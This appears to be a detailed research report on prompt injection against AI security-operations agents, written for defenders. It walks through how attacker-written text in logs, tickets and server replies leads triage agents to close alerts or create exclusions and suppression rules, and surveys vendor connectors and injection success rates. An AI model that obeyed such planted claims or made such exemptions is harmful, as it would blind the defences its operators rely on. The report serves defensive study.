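When an agent wrongly dismisses an alert, the attacker gets past only that alert. If the malware runs again the next day, it can raise another, which gives the agent or a person a new chance to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that planted text fools an agent 90% of the time and that the malware raises one alert a day for 30 days. If each result is independent, the chance of fooling the agent every time is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Real results would not be fully independent, because the same model would be reading similar text each time. Either way, if the agent can create a suppression rule, the attacker may need to fool it only once, because the rule removes the later chances to catch the malware.

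The rule also outlasts the session in which the agent created it. Even if the firm corrected the agent's instructions, replaced the model or removed the planted text from its logs, the rule would still apply until someone deleted it.

A single exemption can also bypass later AI checks. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies alerts as real attacks or false alarms, but it skips any alert that a tuning rule (Microsoft's newer name for a suppression rule) has already resolved. Improving the agent's triage would not help with those alerts. Microsoft tells customers to disable such rules for the alerts they want the agent to examine.

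One exemption can also lead to another. According to Microsoft, when an analyst creates a tuning rule from an alert's page, the portal offers to add the file behind the alert to an allowlist, with the file already selected. An analyst who accepts the offer stops the file from being blocked, as well as hiding the alert.

### How an exemption becomes evidence of approval

Someone who later finds a folder on the exclusion list may reasonably assume that a colleague checked it. AI agents can read these lists too. CrowdStrike's *Exclusions* documents a tool that lets them search exclusions and retrieve the full records. If a different product raised an alert about the same folder, an agent could find the exclusion and treat it as a sign that the company trusts the folder's contents. No published test described in these sources has measured how often that happens.

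Elastic provides better evidence that agents use past verdicts this way. It describes three agents that triage alerts in its own SOC. Before they reach a verdict, the system retrieves cases from the previous 30 days that involved the same detection rule. Elastic instructs the first agent to treat the analysts' closure reasons and summaries as the truth. That agent also reads old case comments, including AI-written summaries. After Elastic added this history and other context, such as investigation guides and staff records, the agents' accuracy rose from 60% to 92%.

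Elastic measured accuracy by comparing the agents' verdicts with the analysts' closure reasons. If an analyst accepted a wrong verdict, the comparison would count it as correct, and later agents would treat it as true. Elastic has also added a button that lets analysts accept the AI's verdict, fill in the closure notes and close the case in one click. This saves time when the verdict is right, but makes it easy for an agent's mistake to enter the record as a human judgement. Removing the history would clearly make these agents less useful.

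Microsoft's triage agent can also store lessons from analysts' feedback and use them as supporting evidence when it classifies similar emails. The system first checks whether a lesson is relevant and consistent with earlier feedback, and stores it only if an authorised person chooses to apply it. Those steps make accidental lessons less likely, but a mistaken approval could still influence many later verdicts.

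Records of exemptions often lack the information a later reader would need to question them. The practitioner newsletter article *DEEP DIVE* describes a suppression that stayed active because someone forgot to set an expiry date. The suppression recorded what to suppress, but not why or who had decided. Some products record more. Defender shows who created a suppression rule, when they did so and how many alerts it has matched, and CrowdStrike keeps an audit log of changes to exclusions and recommends adding a comment. But if a manipulated agent made the exemption, the comment might repeat the attacker's false claim in the agent's words, and a note planted in a log could become the official reason for the exclusion in the company's own records.

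### What an exemption does not give the attacker

Other defences can still detect or block what an exemption lets through. On Windows, a company can use application control to restrict which programs may run. This restriction applies before Defender's antivirus exclusions, so it blocks an attacker's unapproved program even in an excluded folder. Some of Defender's rules against suspicious behaviour also ignore antivirus exclusions. CrowdStrike's ordinary console does not let customers exclude certain protections against software exploits, or alerts from the company's OverWatch threat-hunting service.

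Defenders can also monitor excluded folders through system logs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for File/Path Exclusions* (2025) recommends checking these logs for new files, especially files created by an unusual program or run soon after they appear. This requires an up-to-date list of exclusions and logs that the exemption has not turned off. If EDR were the only source of records, the method would work poorly after a global exclusion in Defender on Linux, but an independent system log could still show the new file.

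An exemption by itself also gives an attacker no access, since excluding a folder on all 4,000 of the firm's computers does not put malware in it. An allowlist entry for an email sender comes closer, because it can help a malicious message reach an employee, but the employee still has to open the attachment or give away a password. The folder exclusion is most useful to an attacker who already has a program running inside the company, like the one whose program wrote the false note in the laptop's logs.

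## Which AI security agents can change exclusions, allowlists and detection rules?

Most AI agents built into security products investigate alerts, close them or draft detection rules. As of late 2026, none of the built-in agents described below has a documented function for creating an exclusion, an allowlist entry or a suppression rule on its own. However, CrowdStrike, Google and Elastic publish add-ons that let a general-purpose AI assistant change some of these settings directly, if its account has the necessary permissions.

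An agent can have one of four levels of control over a setting. At the first level, it can only read the setting. At the second, it can propose a change, which a person then makes. At the third, it makes the change after a person approves. At the fourth, it makes the change on its own. The same agent can have different levels for different settings, so a vendor's description of an agent as "autonomous" doesn't show whether it can create an exemption.

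### Agents built into security products

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs whenever Defender creates an alert of a supported type. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives without human approval, and leaves those it classifies as real attacks open for an analyst. According to Microsoft, the agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, and to read emails if it handles phishing. Microsoft mentions no permission to edit exclusions, tuning rules or detection rules. A customer can give the agent wider permissions than it needs by connecting it to an existing user's account, but the agent would still need a tool that uses them.

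This agent handles only emails that users report and certain cloud and identity alerts, so it would not have received the alert about the unfamiliar program on the employee's laptop. If it had, the false note might have led it to close the alert, but it could not have excluded the program's folder. The cloud alerts include warnings that someone may have disabled a security tool or tampered with logs, so a misled agent could close an alert about an attacker weakening a defence, even though it can't weaken one itself.

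The agent may also reduce the number of standing exemptions, because customers have to turn off any tuning rules that would resolve alerts before the agent gets to them. For emails that users report, these include one of Microsoft's built-in rules. Microsoft describes other Defender agents that write threat briefings, help analysts search for intruders, and raise alerts about attacks that existing detections missed, but it doesn't say that any of them edit exclusions or tuning rules.

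CrowdStrike calls its agents Charlotte AI. The triage agent gives each detection a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. CrowdStrike says security teams use their own criteria and automated procedures to decide whether to close or escalate the detection. Its marketing page *Unleash mission-ready agents* describes a second agent that "recommends and tunes" detection rules, but doesn't explain whether "tunes" means that the agent suggests a better rule or edits the one in use. The description supports only the second level, proposing a change.

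Google's Detection Engineering Agent works from reports about new threats. It summarises the attack, generates artificial log records of it, and tests whether the customer's existing rules would catch it. If not, it drafts a new rule. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent*, the agent doesn't upload the draft, so a person has to review it and create the rule manually.

Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, reported instead that the agent "generates and installs new detection rules automatically". One possible explanation is that people use the agent through an AI assistant, which has a separate tool for creating rules from the same Google service. In one version of the manual, Google Cloud requires little more than a viewer's role, but another version lists permissions to create and update rules and to change their deployment. An assistant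 with those permissions could presumably draft a rule with one tool and install it with the other.

Elastic's Agent Builder, a chat assistant in its security product, also proposes rules. According to Elastic, only users with permission to manage rules see a button that opens the normal rule form with the assistant's suggestions filled in. The assistant retrieves the IDs of a rule's exception lists but not their contents, so it could advise a team on a noisy rule without knowing what the team has already exempted.

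### Connectors that expose a product's settings

An agent can also gain write access through a connector, which lets an AI assistant use another product's functions. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI models to tools and data. Mitra, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticCyOps* that developers would otherwise need a custom connector for every interaction. An MCP server gives the assistant a list of tools with written descriptions. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, and the server passes the request to the product. A vendor can therefore let an assistant edit exclusions without advertising an agent for that purpose.

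CrowdStrike's connector, falcon-mcp, can create, update and delete four types of exclusion, including the sensor visibility exclusions that stop all detection and blocking for the files they cover. One of CrowdStrike's sample requests is for a machine learning exclusion for a script in a temporary folder, on every computer. Excluding files in temporary folders is risky because most programs can write to those folders. The server rejects requests with missing or invalid fields, but CrowdStrike describes no step in which a person approves the exclusion. Whether anyone sees the request first depends on the assistant and its settings, so the connector can operate at either the third or the fourth level.

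According to CrowdStrike's *Module Overview*, the connector can also change firewall rules, the policies that determine what Falcon blocks, and the correlation rules that search for attacks in Falcon's SIEM. It can also change which computers belong to a group. Adding a computer to a group that has an exclusion extends the exclusion to that computer without anyone editing the exclusion itself.

Customers grant read and write permissions separately for most of these functions, so they can withhold write access. In the notice for an earlier version, CrowdStrike called the connector a public preview and asked customers not to use it in production. These documents show what the connector can do, but not how many companies have connected it with write permissions.

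Google's connector for Google Security Operations, its SIEM, gives an assistant a tool for creating detection rules but none for editing existing ones, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*. The assistant can still change what an existing rule catches by editing a separate list that the rule uses. Google suggests keeping lists of trusted domains and address ranges to reduce false positives. If a rule excludes everything on such a list, adding an attacker's address has the same effect as adding an exception to the rule, but the rule's text doesn't change. Each update replaces the whole list, so an assistant adding one entry must resubmit all the others. If it left some out of a list of known malicious addresses, the rules that use the list would stop matching them.

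The same connector can stop logs from reaching the SIEM by disabling or permanently deleting a feed. It can also deactivate a parser, the component that converts raw logs into a searchable form. Google warns that new logs of that type may not be searchable or usable for detection without an active parser. Either change could weaken many detection rules at once.

Another of the connector's tools can run actions in other products the customer has linked to Google's system. Google Cloud's examples include blocking an address on a firewall and isolating a computer through an EDR product. The tool's description includes this instruction for when a user requests an unfamiliar action: "do not say that you can't do it". The model should first search the linked products for a suitable action. Linking a new product can therefore give the assistant new powers without anyone changing the assistant itself.

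Google also tells users of the connector's rule-writing tools to treat the threat summaries as untrusted. It advises validating them strictly or having a person review them, because malicious input could cause "security blind spots".

Microsoft's connector for Sentinel, its SIEM, is more restricted. Microsoft says the connector's tools find and retrieve security data and require only the Security Reader role. It says the available collections also include tools for triage and for building Security Copilot agents. Third-party connectors can do more. Cequence's *Google Chronicle* documents one for Google's SIEM that manages detection rules and deploys them to production. Cequence advises customers who are unsure to start with read-only permissions and add write permissions only when needed.

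Elastic publishes an "agent skill", a package of written instructions and scripts for a general-purpose assistant. Elastic's *Detection Rule Management* describes the skill as creating detection rules and tuning existing ones to reduce false positives. skills.sh's *Agent Trust Hub*, which rates the package as safe, notes that its scripts can create, modify and delete rules. Another script adds endpoint exceptions, which exempt activity from Elastic's endpoint protection. To save time, the skill instructs the assistant to start using its tools immediately, without browsing files first. This instruction doesn't settle whether the assistant should ask before changing a rule.

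The table sorts these functions by the setting they affect. "Writes" covers the third and fourth levels, because the assistant's own settings often determine whether a person must approve a change. A dash means the cited documentation describes no function for changing that setting.

| Agent or connector | EDR exclusions | Firewall rules | Suppression or tuning | Detection rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
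| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | – | – | – (closes single alerts alone) | – |
| Microsoft Sentinel connector | – | – | – | – |
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | – | – | – | Proposes |
| CrowdStrike falcon-mcp | Writes | Writes | Reads cloud suppression rules | Writes |
| Google Detection Engineering Agent | – | – | – | Proposes |
| Google Security Operations connector | Depends on linked products | Depends on linked products | Writes to lists that rules consult | Creates, but cannot edit |
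| Elastic Agent Builder | – | – | – | Proposes |
| Elastic agent skill | Writes endpoint exceptions | – | Can set suppression when creating a rule | Writes |

Google's SIEM also has rule exclusions, which stop chosen detections from raising alerts. Software can create them through the product's API, as Google Cloud's *Manage rule exclusions* explains. Any developer could build that function into a connector, so a dash in the table means only that the vendor hasn't packaged the function for agents, though its product may still support it.

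### Playbooks that act on an agent's verdict

A playbook is a fixed series of automated steps, such as looking up a file's reputation, opening a ticket and isolating a computer. Security teams used playbooks before they had language models. An agent can start a playbook, or a playbook can request a verdict from an agent and act on it.

CrowdStrike calls its playbooks Fusion SOAR workflows. The self-hosted version of its connector can run these workflows on demand, but the CrowdStrike-hosted version cannot. Workflows can also call agents. *Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks*, a practitioner's account by Yovanovich, describes a workflow that used a Charlotte agent to assess a browser that a custom rule had flagged on a computer. The agent returned a verdict of "True Positive", a confidence of 95, and a field stating that the detection was not eligible for automatic closure.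 The workflow can use each field to decide its next step.

In this arrangement, the agent doesn't need permission to change settings, because the playbook makes the change with its own account. Suppose a team adds a step to the playbook that excludes a file whenever the agent is at least 95% confident that the alert is false. Planted text that changed the agent's verdict would then cause the playbook to create the exclusion. An administrator who checked only the agent's permissions would conclude that the agent could not cause an exclusion.

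That playbook is hypothetical, but other products already have the functions it would need. Palo Alto Networks' *CrowdStrike Falcon*, an older guide to connecting CrowdStrike to Palo Alto's automation platform, lists reading and writing exclusions among the required permissions. Tracecat's *Microsoft Sentinel* lists an action that creates or updates a Sentinel alert rule. Microsoft's connector doesn't offer that action.

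Playbooks can also restrict an agent to choosing among steps that someone has written. Google uses them this way, according to TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Its agents gather evidence and reason about alerts, while playbooks keep high-impact actions under analysts' control. The protection depends on whether a playbook requires an analyst's approval before it acts, and TechInformed notes that Google has not published detailed criteria for when containment steps need human approval.

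### Can these agents rewrite firewall rules?

*Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* (Columbus, VentureBeat, 2026) contrasted AI tools that attackers had already manipulated with the autonomous SOC agents that vendors are now shipping. The earlier tools could read data but not change firewall rules, whereas the new agents can change them. According to an OODA Loop brief on the article, nobody had yet exploited this ability in production at scale.

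CrowdStrike's *falcon-mcp* lists searching and managing firewall rules among the connector's functions, so an assistant with the right permissions can change those rules. CrowdStrike groups firewall policies with its other "host-based policies", which apply to individual computers. Changing the rules could expose many computers, but it would not alter a separate firewall between a customer's network and the internet.

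Google's connector could reach that kind of firewall if the customer had linked it. The documented example blocks an address. An assistant could also allow an address only if the firewall's integration offers that action. The manuals for Microsoft's triage agent and Google's Detection Engineering Agent don't describe any ability to change firewall rules.

Customers can give an agent control of firewall rules using tools that vendors already publish, but SOC agents don't generally come with that control. The evidence that agents can change EDR exclusions is at least as strong, because CrowdStrike documents the exact functions for creating and changing them.

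### Why teams want automated tuning

Tuning a noisy detection rule by hand is slow and repetitive. An analyst has to find the rules that raise the most alerts, read a sample of those alerts, and work out what the harmless ones have in common. The analyst then writes an exemption that covers the harmless cases without hiding real attacks, and checks over the following days whether alerts have dropped. Much of this work is searching and comparing text, which language models can do quickly.

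Elastic's skill automates many of these steps. It includes a tool that can list the ten noisiest rules of the past three days, and it tells the assistant to fetch a rule's definition before adding an endpoint exception and to limit the scope of every exception. Google employee David French experimented with similar work soon after the company launched its connectors. *Tuning Rules in Google Security Operations Using Gemini and MCP Servers* (French, 2025) presents a video demonstration of Google's Gemini model tuning detection rules, but the demonstration does not measure how much time the method saves or how good the resulting rules are.

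Agents could also help remove exemptions. The SigmaHQ history suggests that people rarely revisit old ones, and an agent could check hundreds of entries for those that are no longer needed. CrowdStrike's connector already has tools to search for and delete exclusions.

Vendors have published figures for the benefits of AI agents, but the available figures concern triage:

| Who reported it | Reported benefit | How they measured it |
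|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Analysts detected malicious emails up to 550% faster | Controlled comparisons using simulated phishing |
| Microsoft | A hospital network saved more than 200 analyst hours a month | A customer's result, which Microsoft reported |
| Google | A typical 30-minute analysis took 60 seconds | Google's own figure for an agent that handled over 5 million alerts in a year |
| CrowdStrike | Over 98% accuracy in triage | Agreement with the decisions of CrowdStrike's own analysts |

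The first figure comes from Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025), and the second, about St. Luke's University Health Network, from Microsoft (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google's figures. All these figures come from companies that sell the agents, and Google's announcement gave no false-positive rates or range of results across customers. CrowdStrike's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed attacks. In 10,000 detections, 98% agreement would leave 200 disagreements. If the agent had escalated 200 false alarms, it would have wasted some time, but if it had dismissed 200 attacks, the result would be far worse.

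None of these figures measures automated tuning. A fast, accurate triage agent might still write exemptions that are too broad, because tuning requires it to predict what a rule will match in future as well as judge the current alert. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations. The survey found that most current benchmarks omit the evidence needed to judge whether an agent can safely make changes, including how it behaves when given hostile text.

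## How does attacker-written text reach the agent, and how often does it change the agent's judgement?

Almost any record of what attackers send, type or run can carry their text to a security agent. In one experiment on artificial security logs, planted claims of authority led a small 2024 language model to label 68% of attacks harmless. Simple defences reduced that to 15–33%. Models from late 2026 resist planted instructions much better, but the published figures for them come from tests of coding, browsing and general computer use.

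### Text that outsiders can write

According to Pandey and Bhujang, an outsider can write the text in several fields, including web addresses, browser names, attempted usernames, the body of a web request, the domain name in a lookup and the raw log message. A security agent may also read emails, files and tickets. An attacker who already has a program running inside the company can write in more places.

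| Where the text appears | Who can write it | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address, browser name, other headers and body of a web request | Anyone who can reach the website | The attack itself is often in these fields |
| Username and domain in a failed login | Anyone who can reach the login service | They show which accounts someone is trying to enter |
| Domain name in a lookup | Whoever chose the name, or a program on the network | Some malware smuggles data out inside these names |
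| Reply from an outside server | The server's owner | It helps to identify what the server does |
| File name, metadata, or comments in a script | The file's author | They help to identify the program and its origin |
| Name and command line of a scheduled task | A user or program with rights on the computer | They show how malware restarts itself |
| Email headers, subject and body | Any sender | A phishing message works through its text |
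| Support ticket | Staff, customers, or anyone whose email becomes a ticket | It may record the reason for an unusual change |

Some of these fields have room for several sentences. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* points out that the web standard sets no maximum length for the browser name. LevelBlue's tester found documentation that limited Windows usernames to 20 characters, then attempted a login with 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain field. The login failed, but Windows recorded all 240 characters. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix.

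Text from a blocked attack can still reach the agent. When a web firewall rejects a request, it can log the request's contents, including the browser name. SC Media reports that researchers used such log entries to manipulate agents that later read them.

An agent can also collect attacker-written text during its own investigation. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that investigates compromised computers. When the agent looked into a suspicious connection, the outside server's reply contained the planted text. The paper also cites a malware sample containing text meant to make an AI tool report that it had found no malware.

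Text that enters a log may never reach the model, because a SIEM splits records into fields and may shorten, rename or drop some of them. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive this process in a production SIEM, then tested whether planted text in each field reached the agents and steered them. Such testing is a better guide to a company's exposure than a list of writable fields, which may include fields that the SIEM drops. The poster's abstract gives no counts or success rates.

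At least one commercial product has had this weakness. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, reports that attackers could use log entries to inject instructions into Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers. The flaw has since been fixed.

### Why security teams cannot simply delete it

The fields where attackers can plant text also contain the evidence the agent needs to judge an alert. In an attempted SQL injection, the malicious database command is in the web address or the body of the request. A list of attempted usernames can show whether an employee has forgotten a password or an intruder is trying stolen accounts. Hiding these fields from the agent would protect it from any text planted in them, but leave it little basis for a verdict.

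*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents Sieve, a tool that uses a language model to write programs that search logs. The paper states that any line an attacker could write to influence the model is also one that an analyst would typically need to think about.

Sieve's model reads a few sample lines to learn the format of a log, and the resulting program does the searching. Operators can therefore strip suspicious text from the samples without losing much. This works less well for an agent that has to decide whether an event is harmless, because it needs the event's contents to do so.

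Removing only the dangerous words is hard because a filter would have to separate text aimed at the model from text aimed at the website, and both may be in the same field. The filter would also have to leave harmless text alone, such as a product name containing "drop table". And it could miss a false claim that the IT department has approved a program, because the claim may contain no suspicious words.

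### Commands, false authority and false evidence

Attackers can try to change an agent's judgement with a direct command, such as telling the model to ignore its operator's instructions or to call an event harmless. They can also falsely claim that the text comes from someone the model should trust, or that such a person has already approved the activity. The note in the laptop's logs was a claim of this kind.

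An attacker can mislead the agent with false evidence, which contains no instructions and doesn't mention the model. For example, an attacker might name a malicious file after a maintenance tool and run it when the company normally installs updates. The agent then concludes that the activity is scheduled maintenance. The HiddenFace backdoor similarly named its firewall rule "Cortana" to make it look legitimate, though to a person rather than an agent.

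A defence that stopped a model from ever following instructions in its data would block direct commands, but false evidence could still mislead the model. An agent is supposed to change its mind in response to evidence, so it also has to judge whether that evidence is true.

In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON poster, Wilson of Microsoft tested a triage agent by altering one piece of evidence in each trial. Wilson found that changing one attacker-controlled field could change the agent's verdict while its reasoning stayed coherent, "so the failure reads exactly like good work". An analyst who checked only the agent's explanation might find nothing wrong. Wilson recommends that teams first monitor for alerts that agents close silently, because a person at least sees an unnecessary escalation.

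False authority and false evidence are particularly well suited to obtaining exemptions. Many false alarms are benign triggers, and the event itself often doesn't include the business reason for the activity. To justify an exemption, an analyst or agent therefore has to look for signs that someone approved the activity or that it happens regularly. A false note recording approval fits what they are looking for, so it would look less out of place in a log than a command to exempt a folder.

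### What Pandey and Bhujang measured

Pandey and Bhujang provide the most detailed results on security logs. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each task, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, using field names and attack types from two public research datasets. The malicious entries covered SQL injection, attempts to reach forbidden files, logins with stolen passwords, command injection, data hidden in domain lookups, and suspicious scanning. They added planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry and gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024.

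The model had three tasks: classify an entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. For each task, the experimenters tried four kinds of planted text. Besides direct commands and false authority, they tried forged structure, which imitates the formatting around a log entry or an analyst's final verdict, and commands dressed up as encoded data. They also compared four ways of presenting the entries:

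- With no defence, the model received the fields as plain text after a brief description of its role.
- With structured prompts, labels marked where each field began and ended, and the instructions stated that field values were untrusted data.
- The third version added a filter that removed suspicious keywords.
- The fourth used structured prompts without the filter and restricted the model's answer to a few fixed options.

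The three tasks, four kinds of text and four presentations make 48 conditions. The experimenters counted a success when the model labelled an attack harmless, recommended no action or discouraged escalation. They also counted a success when the model's summary accepted the planted text, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the event was harmless.

Direct commands changed none of the classifications, with or without defences, and worked at most 15% of the time in the other two tasks. Commands disguised as encoded data failed in all three tasks. The table gives success rates for the two kinds of text that often worked, and the average over all four kinds.

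| Task and planted text | No defence | Structured prompts | Structured prompts and keyword filter | Structured prompts and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommended response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
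| Recommended response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all tasks and kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Claims of false authority worked best in classification, the task closest to deciding whether an alert is false. One of the paper's examples describes the malicious entry as already approved, and an attacker could use the same kind of claim to justify an exemption. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still recognised the attack but gave too much weight to the supposed authority.

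Structured prompts, which change the formatting and instructions, reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification from 68% to 15%, but they helped much less with summaries. With no defence, forged structure succeeded in 96% of summaries, although none explicitly labelled the event harmless. The model left out the attack, played it down or wrote that nobody needed to act. A monitoring system that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

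The averages make the defences look stronger than they would be against a capable attacker, because half of each average comes from two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. With fixed answers, the average was 11.8%, but the most effective kind of text for each task succeeded 33%, 38% and 20% of the time. With the keyword filter, those rates were 22%, 35% and 21%. So fixed answers had the lowest average but did not clearly protect best, although the differences are small for samples of 120. Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error for the main results at about 7 to 9 percentage points.

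The rise from 15% to 33% when the experimenters restricted the classifier's answers is surprising. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction comes too late, after the model has read the false claim, and that having fewer answers to choose from pushes more borderline cases towards "benign". They did not test this explanation separately.

These rates are a poor forecast for a security agent in late 2026. The experiment used one small, old model and artificial logs, which lack the shortened fields and formatting quirks of real ones. The model judged each entry without tools, so it could not look up the supposed approval or search for related activity. Tools might have helped it discover the deception, but they would also have exposed it to more attacker-written text. The experiment didn't test false evidence on its own, without an instruction, or let an attacker improve the text after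 seeing the model's response.

The 0% for direct commands is a narrow result, because the planted text used a famous formula that developers have trained models to resist and that could itself have made the entry look suspicious. LevelBlue's tester used less familiar commands and got three unnamed models to report a false source address when summarising a log entry. In one case the model also reported the event on a different computer, which could mislead investigators. These single demonstrations don't give a success rate, but they show that direct commands can still work when they ask for something less obvious than a verdict that the activity is harmless.

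Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator, based on older research, to predict the model's behaviour. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but the actual rate was zero. Results from one generation of models, including Pandey and Bhujang's own, can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

### Other experiments on security data

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in commercial use on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The text was meant to hide an attacker's activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%.

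That is about three times the average Pandey and Bhujang found without defenses, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The models, goals and planted text all differed, and Pandey and Bhujang's average included many attempts with text that almost never worked on their model.

Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time may not flag any of them, but a model that reads them together can still follow the combined message. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. It is a particular concern for security agents because their job is to connect scattered records. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and checks on the model's output reduced successful attacks by 90.4% but left a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

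The wording of the analyst's own request can greatly affect whether planted text changes the agent's judgement. Nakajima planted text in the details of a scheduled task on a compromised Windows computer, then asked an agent to inspect the scheduled tasks. The text combined a false claim of authority with a command to report no threat. Nakajima tested four models with four versions of the request and ran each combination 50 times, for 800 trials in all. The first version set out the steps of the investigation and required a fixed output format, and the other three were progressively more casual.

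| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured request | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The planted text worked on qwen3-235B in every trial with two versions of the request, but in none with the structured version. A company that tested its agent only with structured requests could therefore see it pass, and still have it fail when a hurried analyst asks for a quick look.

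Nakajima credits the fixed format, although Pandey and Bhujang saw a rise when they restricted their model's answers. The restrictions differed in that Nakajima asked for specific reasons and notable tasks, while Pandey and Bhujang let their model choose a verdict without supporting it. Nakajima's structured request also listed the signs to look for, so the results can't isolate the effect of the format. Requiring a model to report evidence may help more than just limiting its choice of verdicts.

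Smaller models did badly in two informal tests. *The blind sentinel*, by emergingevaluationsproject, placed one poisoned log among ten, and the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs on average. The average was 55.6% when the tester phrased the planted instruction in security language to look more like an ordinary event. One 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, followed the injected instructions every time.

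The other test, in Wolf Solutions' *Smarter model, easier to fool*, used an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had adapted for security work. The model correctly identified several real attack techniques, but all eight injections fooled it into rating the event as informational with 100% confidence. Eight trials are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they show that a model can be good at recognising attacks and still trust an attacker's account of them.

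### How well do current models resist injection?

The newest models are much harder to manipulate than gpt-4o-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. GPT-6 Sol, a related model, resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attempts, according to Cross's article on OpenAI's October results, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

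Outside tests give attackers several attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents through text in untrusted content. *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

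AI companies now use attacks from these competitions to test new models. The figures for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports Anthropic's results.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's internal test, per attempt | 2.87% |
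| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, at least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

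A low success rate per attempt can add up when attempts take little effort, as they do for anyone who can send requests to a public website. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.87% success rate would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. At a 0.21% success rate, the chance would be about 3%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and repeated ones may attract attention.

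OpenAI's internal figure may also be optimistic because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the internal test uses GPT-Red's attacks too. Gray Swan's test is more independent, but it used 1,810 selected attacks from competitions in early 2026, and new attacks designed specifically for Astra might succeed more often. The results for the two companies' models may also come from different versions of Gray Swan's test, so small differences between them mean little.

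Not every security team will use one of these models. Nakajima tested two models with downloadable weights because investigators handle sensitive data and may need to work without sending it to an outside company. One of the two followed the planted text in nearly every trial unless the request was tightly structured. Teams with the strongest reasons to keep their logs private may therefore have less resistant agents.

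None of these system-card or Gray Swan results is described as using security logs. OpenAI lists coding, tool use and computer use as the settings for the Gray Swan test, with harms such as data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It used cloud logs and agents that fix software faults, and found attack success rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

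Another limit of the general tests is that they only measure whether instructions in untrusted content can redirect an agent towards a harmful action. An agent can also exclude a folder because a malicious file looks like scheduled maintenance. In that case it is doing the job its operator gave it and has not followed a planted instruction. A model could resist every attack in the Gray Swan test and still make this mistake.

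## Have manipulated agents taken real actions, and has any created an exemption?

Researchers have manipulated AI agents into taking real actions. In one test, a security system blocked its own network's gateway, and in another, a coding agent redirected a domain's web and email traffic. None of the published results clearly shows an agent creating an exclusion, allowlist entry or suppression rule for an attacker. The incident reports discussed below don't describe a real attack that did so either, but such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

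In a conclusive test, a security agent with permission to change a defence would read text that an attacker could have written, and then create an exemption in the product's settings. Every known case lacks at least one of these elements.

### A security system that blocked its own gateway

Nguyen came closest by testing a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model read the logs and its decisions went straight to a firewall. Earlier experiments, including those of Pandey and Bhujang, measured whether planted text changed a model's labels, summaries or advice. Nguyen tested whether such text could also make the system act, and calls this "actuator hijacking", after the part of a machine that carries out a movement. The attacker had no access to the security system and could only cause activity on a monitored computer, as any intruder does.

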